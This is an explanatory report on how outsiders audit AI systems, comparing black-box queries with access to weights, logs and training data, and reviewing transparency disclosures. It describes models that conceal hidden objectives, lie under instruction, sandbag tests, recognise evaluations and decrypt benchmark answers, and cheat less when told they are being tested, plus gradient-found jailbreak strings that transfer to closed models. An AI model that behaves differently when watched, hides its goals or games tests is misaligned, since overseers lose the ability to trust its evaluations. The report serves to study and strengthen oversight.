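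Readers have to take some of this on trust too. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, but this means outsiders cannot check the scenarios for mistakes. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also does business with the companies it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this makes the ranking wrong, and another group could write its own scenarios and see whether the order holds.

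### The case that outside testing is enough

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms for a living, thinks black-box methods are good enough for real auditing. She wrote *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, in reply to Casper and colleagues, who had listed five limits of such audits.

O'Neil accepts some of the limits of black-box tests but denies that they are faults. The tests cannot show which component of a system went wrong, but O'Neil says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. They also give little help with repairs, but O'Neil argues that an auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix. O'Neil agrees that methods for explaining a model from its outputs are unreliable, and says this is because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. A system could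 also pass tests for discrimination while reasoning badly, but O'Neil doesn't mind how it reasons if it consistently passes a good set of tests.

This is persuasive for a system that scores loan applicants or patients, but less so for a chatbot. "Consistently" is a demanding standard for a system that accepts any sentence, because a model that has passed ten thousand tests may still fail on a request nobody thought to include.

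Casper and colleagues had also worried that black-box auditors must guess which inputs to try. O'Neil replies that her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they show how a system treated actual people. But she gets that data from companies that hire her or regulators that insist on it, which this report calls outside-the-box access. She makes a strong case that auditors don't need the weights, but her own practice suggests that they do need the records. ProPublica could do without Northpointe's help only because a public body held the scores and Florida law let reporters ask for them, but no public body holds ChatGPT's logs.

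### Bans, lawsuits and models that change

Outsiders also need the company to tolerate their tests. To find out whether a chatbot will write election disinformation, a researcher has to ask it for some, and to the company this looks just like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service and enforcement against misuse also discourage honest testing. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they run such tests or publish the results.

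Outside researchers have some reason to fear that companies will close their accounts. Reid Southen, an artist who works in film, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, and Midjourney responded by banning his account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political adverts from volunteers, a form of data donation.

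The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorised access. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled that academics who wanted to set up fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaching the sites' terms. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy helps researchers looking for security flaws, but it is less clear whether it covers those looking for bias. A company can still close an account for almost any reason, and it can sue for breach of contract. Most researchers could not afford to defend such a case, even if they expected to win.

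Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, are a more ordinary obstacle but may stop more audits. Confirming OpenAI's figure on stereotypes requires 3,000 pairs of answers, or 6,000 requests, which would take four months at 50 a day. The API usually allows far more, but if auditors use it, the company can object, as Anthropic did, that they tested the wrong thing.

A model may have changed by the time someone tries to check an outsider's findings. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) points out that models change frequently after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. When NPR published its story, Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice, so a reader who repeated the test that week might have got different answers.

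Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to measure such drift in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They first reported that between March and June, OpenAI's GPT-4 had almost entirely lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to call any number prime and the June version composite, so the model's default answer had changed, though probably not its ability. Users had still received a different product under the same name. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the mistake without OpenAI's help because Chen, Zaharia and Zou had published their questions.

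### A promise not to punish researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that the major companies commit to a safe harbour that protects good-faith researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* divides it into two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment would be not to sue over public-interest research that follows accepted practice for reporting flaws, such as warning the company before publishing. The technical commitment would be not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing that work.

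Anyone caught misusing a chatbot could try to claim this protection by saying they were doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, and give people whose accounts they close a proper appeal. Researchers would also have to follow the reporting rules to keep the protection, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon is unlikely to do that. The proposal seems to require little of the companies, since researchers would get no information that paying customers don't already have.

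Some companies run programmes that give chosen researchers access, often with free credits. Longpre and colleagues consider these programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they represent few communities, have too little money and are not independent of the company's interests. A company that chooses the researchers can also exclude the critics it fears most. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, wants Congress to enable independent research on AI safety.

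Companies have taken up the idea only in part. Several already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but these promises often excluded faults in what a model writes. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety, though how far the protection reached remained unclear. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed targeted safe harbours among the steps that policymakers and developers should take, which suggests that the full pair of commitments had not become normal practice nearly two years after the proposal. They would also require that auditors follow established best practices and that the protection leave no gap in liability when a test causes harm, which Longpre's team stressed less.

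## What does access to internals let an auditor find?

Testers can show without the company's help that an AI system treats people badly, so the case for deeper access rests on the faults they miss. Casper and colleagues framed this debate in 2024 by arguing that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil disagrees. Researchers have since begun to give the same auditor different levels of access and count what it finds at each level. The results vary widely by task, and deeper access has often added less than Casper and colleagues' argument would suggest.

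### What the weights make possible

An auditor with access to a chatbot's weights can use them to search for inputs that make it fail, while a black-box tester has to guess. She computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and uses it to adjust the input towards one that makes the model misbehave. These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to try.

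Casper and colleagues note that attackers used an open-weight model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they could not access. The attacks then worked on the closed models too. This is good evidence that access to weights helps in finding failures, but it also shows that an outsider can sometimes use the weights of a different model instead.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this may only hide an ability the model still has, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can bring it back. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In controlled settings, fine-tuning a limited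 set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a small, fixed set of examples exposed this behaviour even though the auditor did not know the trigger. A black-box tester would have had to try prompts one by one to find it.

Auditors can find other faults by examining a model's training data and records. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who could read the training records might notice this.

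Much of this evidence shows that certain methods need the weights, but not that an auditor who uses them finds more than one who spends the same effort on queries. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, because querying a system gives direct evidence of how it behaves. They leave open the question of when an auditor needs more. Whatever the answer, Casper and colleagues seem right in their more modest conclusion that every audit should state what access the auditor had.

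### An exchange rate for access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and how much computing power she could use for the analysis. In place of a human auditor, they used a small neural network called a probe. They trained it on examples with known answers, such as replies they knew to be lies, and then scored it on new examples. They measured computing power by the size of the probe.

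The probe's access increased in steps. At the lowest level, it received only the model's answer. At the next, it also received the model's raw score or the probabilities of its words. Later levels added the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between the model's input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times, then drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If a single line connects "full access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can make up for poor access by running more queries. If no line connects them, more queries from the company won't replace the missing access.

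### Unequal treatment is mostly a matter of counting

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for it to audit, each with five inputs. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

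A worked example shows why access matters so little here. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, a gap of 0.15. An auditor who submits n applications from each group will estimate that gap with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.45 × 0.55/n)

With 50 applications per group, the standard error is about 0.10. Her estimate could easily fall between −0.05 and 0.35, so she might well be unable to rule out equal treatment. With 1,000 per group, the standard error is about 0.02, and the range narrows to between 0.11 and 0.19. She doesn't need the weights for this. They would mainly let her run as many applications as she liked, which the lender could also do by raising her query limit. She would still need to know what real applicants are like, which she can't learn from the weights.

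Queries can also find faults more specific than an average gap. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict which stroke patients would die or lose their independence, using 25 facts about each patient. They planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some treated a known danger sign as a good sign, and the rest had an arbitrary jump in predicted risk, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times through queries alone and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs.

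Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two models that had no faults. Its description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) also planted a fault of the kind that worries people in AI ethics. They trained a network on simulated records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families took dying patients home, so the network underestimated these women's risk of death. GPT-6 Astra, with a tool for running calculations, identified the group in all six runs. Across the study, it did as well with queries as with the weights.

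The stroke audits also produced many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, most of them because the problem was real but very small. Liu and Yang could not find the problem in the model for 15% of the 1,089, though some of these reports may hold for one kind of patient. The prompt had told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of fault to look for. An auditor of a chatbot rarely gets such a hint, and the system she is testing accepts any text, not just 25 facts about a patient.

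### When the company falsifies the answers

All these results assume that the company answers the auditor honestly. Fairwashing means presenting an unfair system as fair, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes it as using a model that appears fair only during audits. For example, a lender could recognise the auditor's account and use a more generous model for it than for customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that both regulation and public image give a company reason to appear fair, whether or not it is. A company can also fairwash its explanations by offering a respectable rule that fits its decisions but didn't produce them.

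Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch one form of this, in which the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In the lending example, the auditor asks about an applicant whom the model would reject, and the developer sends the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would approve. The researchers measured the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

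When the probe had access only to the model's decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the level of chance, no matter how many queries it had or how large it was. This is because "approved" alone contains no details of the application. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. That last gain probably came because the layer nearest the input keeps details of the application that later layers discard.

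These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69. A well-equipped auditor should do better, since that average includes probes with very few queries, but 0.69 is far from proof that a particular answer was false. Still, this is the clearest case in the study where no number of queries can replace access.

But access to the model may not be the only remedy. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes comparing the answers the auditor receives with a second source of data, which need not match perfectly. For example, an auditor could ask real applicants what the lender told them. If the lender treats them worse than her test cases, she has caught it without seeing any internals.

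Access to internals can also fail to expose a dishonest company, which could falsify the activations along with its answers or hand over the weights of a model it doesn't use. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single output, but their experiment didn't test this, because the simulated developer passed on the genuine activations for the substituted input. An auditor who fears fairwashing therefore needs some assurance, beyond the weights themselves, that she is examining the model customers get.

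### Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

For their last task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model had to say whether simple statements were true, and in some conversations its instructions told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model was under those instructions and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its average AUROC depended on both access and the number of transcripts (records of a question and a reply) available to it:

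| | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Having the activations of one hidden layer for 100 transcripts was slightly more useful than having 3,000 transcripts without them. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. This suggests that an auditor looking for lies of this kind wouldn't need the whole model. The company could run the model and send her the activations of one layer.

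The comparison probably makes black-box auditors look worse than they are. Without hidden layers, the probe worked from little more than counts of the words in the question and the reply. A person could have caught most of these lies by checking the answers in an encyclopedia. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

Fact-checking helps much less when a model lies about itself, for example by denying that it knows something, and the probes also did badly on such lies. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on three kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In the first, a model claims not to know the answer to a question from a user who has mentioned a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicts an established description of itself. With full access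 and the most data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds. On lies about which answer is right, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

More data and deeper access sometimes made the probes less accurate. Extra transcripts slightly lowered their scores on unfamiliar lies, and for one kind of lie they did best with word probabilities and worse when hidden layers were added. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor who relied on such a detector could clear a model that lied in a new way, and her deep access would make the mistake look more authoritative.

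### Searching for a hidden objective

In another kind of experiment, called an auditing game, investigators examine a flawed model without being told what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, an automated system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim.

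Four teams then tried to work out the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

The game supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but not very strongly. Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure may be due as much to the team or its luck as to its access. If a winning team had both the weights and the training data, we also can't tell how much each one helped, which matters because a company might agree to show one and not the other.

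Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained each version not to confess. The agent ran 16 investigations of each version with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't need the model's weights, raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, from many different openings supplied by a helper model. The next best tools, which also don't need the weights, made the model write the user's side of a conversation or begin its reply with words the agent had chosen.

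One version of the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

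Those white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. On other versions they made little difference or slightly lowered the rate. One tool altered the activations to push the model towards honesty, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because the model began to admit to faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

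The best black-box tools rely on removing the chat format or writing the start of the model's reply, and ChatGPT users can't do either. A company could let auditors do both without revealing any weights, so this may be the easiest useful concession for it to make.

Some results also favour access to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal what it had inferred about a user, but its activations during the refusal contained strong signals of female gender. Such signals would help an auditor check whether a chatbot infers its users' gender without saying so.

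### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know the right answer when they score an auditor. But a planted fault may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well four white-box tools detected the quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect in models that had picked them up more realistically, during a normal stage of training, than in models trained on them afterwards.

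In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 described a short function that produces random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so it had evidently been relying on the names rather than the arithmetic. An AI agent carries out this sort of investigation for a dollar or two, and it only has to edit prompts and count the results.

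The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that describe a model's activations. All three tools had done well in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

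This weakens the argument that auditors need internals to find causes. Black-box experiments can identify what in the input triggers a behaviour, which is often what an engineer needs to reproduce it, but they can't show what in the training made the model respond that way. Karvonen and colleagues recognise that the test also favoured queries, because it could include only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt.

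### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test. Like fairwashing, it shows the auditor better behaviour than the public gets, but nobody at the company has to intend it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

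An outsider can sometimes measure the effect by adding one sentence to a prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one artificial task. It is still a reason to be cautious about the 4.1% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.2, because the model may have recognised some of those scenarios as tests.

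Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, though it cites experiments in which models' reasoning about being tested reduced their covert misbehaviour.

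The hardest case for an outsider is a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it. Its outputs may give no sign that it recognised the test, but its activations might. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes used a model's activations to distinguish test-like situations from real ones. It also describes experiments in which altering those activations changed whether the model complied with harmful requests.

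*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, for which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how much this belief changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

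That is a reasonable complaint, because a reader can't tell how far to discount the other results. Anthropic could probably find out. Its safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

Detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so is perhaps the use of white-box access that would be hardest to replace, but the tools for it are also hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their negative result matters most for questions like this, where no edit to the prompt would reveal the true cause. The 43% figure is therefore useful, but it could be much too high or much too low.

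Hsu and Arnesen's method compares a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, so an auditor doesn't need to interpret the model's internal states. The auditor does need records of real use, and the company holds most of these for a closed chatbot. Access to these logs may therefore be a better safeguard than access to the weights against both fairwashing and test recognition.

### What the laboratory leaves out

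Goyal and colleagues could plot their curves only because they had every level of access to the models and knew the right answers. No outsider is in that position with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The study's fairness and manipulation results come from classifiers with five inputs, and its four language models are much less capable than the leading closed ones. Across those four, the AUROC for detecting lies from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, so a rule about access that suits one model could be wrong for another. A regulator shouldn't conclude from these results that access to one hidden layer is enough to audit ChatGPT.

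The experiments also study models by themselves, without the filters, hidden instructions and guesses about the user that a closed product adds. Goyal and colleagues leave access to documents, logs and training data for later work. Those internals bear most directly on a company's decisions, so the best comparison so far doesn't cover the kind of access with the strongest ethical case.

A company could fill much of this gap by planting faults in copies of its own closed model, giving several outside teams different levels of access, and publishing how many faults each team found. It would have to give some teams logs and documents but no weights, and include faults that arose in ordinary training as well as planted ones. Until a company does something like this, claims about how much access an auditor of a leading chatbot needs will be extrapolated from much smaller or more open systems.

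## What do AI companies tell everyone, and can critics use it?

Most critics of AI systems will never get special access, so they have to work with what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced since 2023, is a useful measure of how much companies disclose. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that their makers and other companies use to build products.

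### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model, and the company gets a point for each one it answers publicly in enough detail. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested them, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

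For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two researchers score every answer separately. The two agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
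| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six |

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score so far. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

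Companies disclose least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points on questions about its size, languages and subject matter, and about whether outsiders can see or recreate it. They earned 25% for information about how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental effects of building their models. But every company published the rules its users must follow.

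The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The groups are small, but the pattern is worrying for ethics because ordinary users also bear risks and have much less power to demand answers.

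### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

The average score dropped 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but this is a poor estimate of how much more secretive companies became, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones, adapted 36 from old ones, and made some of them harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

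The set of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the drop in the average score. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined averaged about 22.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This matters because the reports that researchers had to compile themselves scored about half as much as those from companies. The average for the seven companies that submitted their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points, on a stricter test. Large gains by IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, nearly offset the others' losses.

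Some companies did disclose less, though. On questions that had not changed, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, then stopped giving a figure. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Wan and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how many answers to the nine unchanged questions got better or worse. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some of the best-known companies became more secretive, but not that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

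The rise in 2024 also calls for caution. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the 2023 questions for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, but asked companies for reports instead of searching for the information themselves. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions. The public learned more from these disclosures, perhaps partly because of the Index, but some of the increase may have come from facts that the 2023 search had missed.

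### Few figures on harm

Critics of AI ethics often care most about what happens after a company releases a model. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers what 13 organisations disclose about this, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Its publisher, Partnership on AI, is a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies.

It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how AI might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but not how often people misuse the models in other ways. Even the leading companies had made only moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress.

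Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. The testers who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms could show that some answers might make a voter miss a deadline, but only the companies could estimate how many voters received such answers. Partnership on AI says that companies that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, so publishing more of these figures seems feasible. It also warns that companies and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which helps regulators but is of little use to journalists.

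### What a system card lets a critic do

Critics can learn from a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, which problems the company looked for and what it found. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows that a monitor flagged about 1 in 1,600 simulated coding tasks for serious misbehaviour. A critic can hold OpenAI to that rate when the next model comes out. She can also notice what a card leaves out, as cheema did with Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. But without the tasks, she can't tell how many cases OpenAI's monitor missed.

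Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability scores help sell a product, while risk results could help someone sue. IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

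IBM gave one of its models a score of 0.85 for discrimination, on a scale where higher is better. A reader can't tell from this whether the model insulted someone in 15% of its answers or did something much milder. With the code and prompts, an expert can run the test, read the answers and decide whether the score is meaningful.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Outsiders can't rule this out without the data or a trustworthy account of what was in it.

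System cards are even less help to someone who wants to confirm that a problem has been fixed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and none of the three gave outsiders enough to repeat them. Critics therefore have to trust a company's claim that it has fixed a bias, unless they can measure the same bias by using the ordinary product.

### Published values

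OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of companies that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, priority over Claude's other ethical commitments. People can object to either ranking without technical knowledge or access to the model. This is probably the public's most direct way to criticise a company's values, because the company has written them down.

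These documents also help critics tell a policy from a mistake. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss the side effects of a medicine. If it should answer under the published rules, a critic can show that the company failed to meet its own standard. If it should refuse, she can criticize the rule itself. Without published rules, she doesn't know which complaint to make. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed unqualified medical, legal and financial advice among the types of risk the company had considered, but Wan and colleagues found no similar statement for Llama 4.

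A model may not follow a rule its company has published. NPR's reporters got several chatbots to break their rule against recommending candidates. Critics can find such a breach with only black-box access, but they may need much more to find out why it happened. The model may not have learned the rule, or the company may have given it a conflicting instruction in a system prompt that nobody else can see.

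The rules also show only the final decision and the reasons a company is willing to state. They don't show who objected, which alternatives the company rejected or whether commercial worries decided the matter. An inquiry into whether the company acted in good faith would still need its emails and meeting minutes.

### Open weights without the recipe

An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, so a critic can use any method that needs the weights, and she doesn't have to ask permission. Her copy also stays the same, so other people can repeat her tests years later. This is a big advantage over a closed chatbot, which might change the following week.

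Critics usually don't get a record of how a company made its model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has no obvious reason to understate what open developers share. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so a fuller release is possible, at least for a public body.

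The Index scores support the same conclusion. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged about 81 in 2025, but the more influential open developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30. Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of its flagship model. Critics can learn little from weights about whether a company trained a model on pirated books or what it paid the people who labelled its data.

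Open weights can also make it harder to learn how people use a model. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, so the developer doesn't hold all the logs.

Another limitation is that the most capable models are closed. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models trail them by about four months on average. Critics can learn a lot about language models in general from open ones, but a fault in an open model is weak evidence that ChatGPT has the same fault. A company may also stop releasing its flagship model's weights, as Mistral did when it moved from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3.

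### A record that outsiders could recalculate

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies rarely share this kind of internal data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". She does the same for every token in the test and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

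loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A probability of 0.25 for "chocolate" would add 1.39 to the sum, and a probability of 0.5 would add 0.69, so a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model typically gives to the right token, that probability was rising by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

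Other outsiders then argued about what this meant. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objected that public information could explain most of the jump. gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line might show OpenAI catching up, and the pace might not last.

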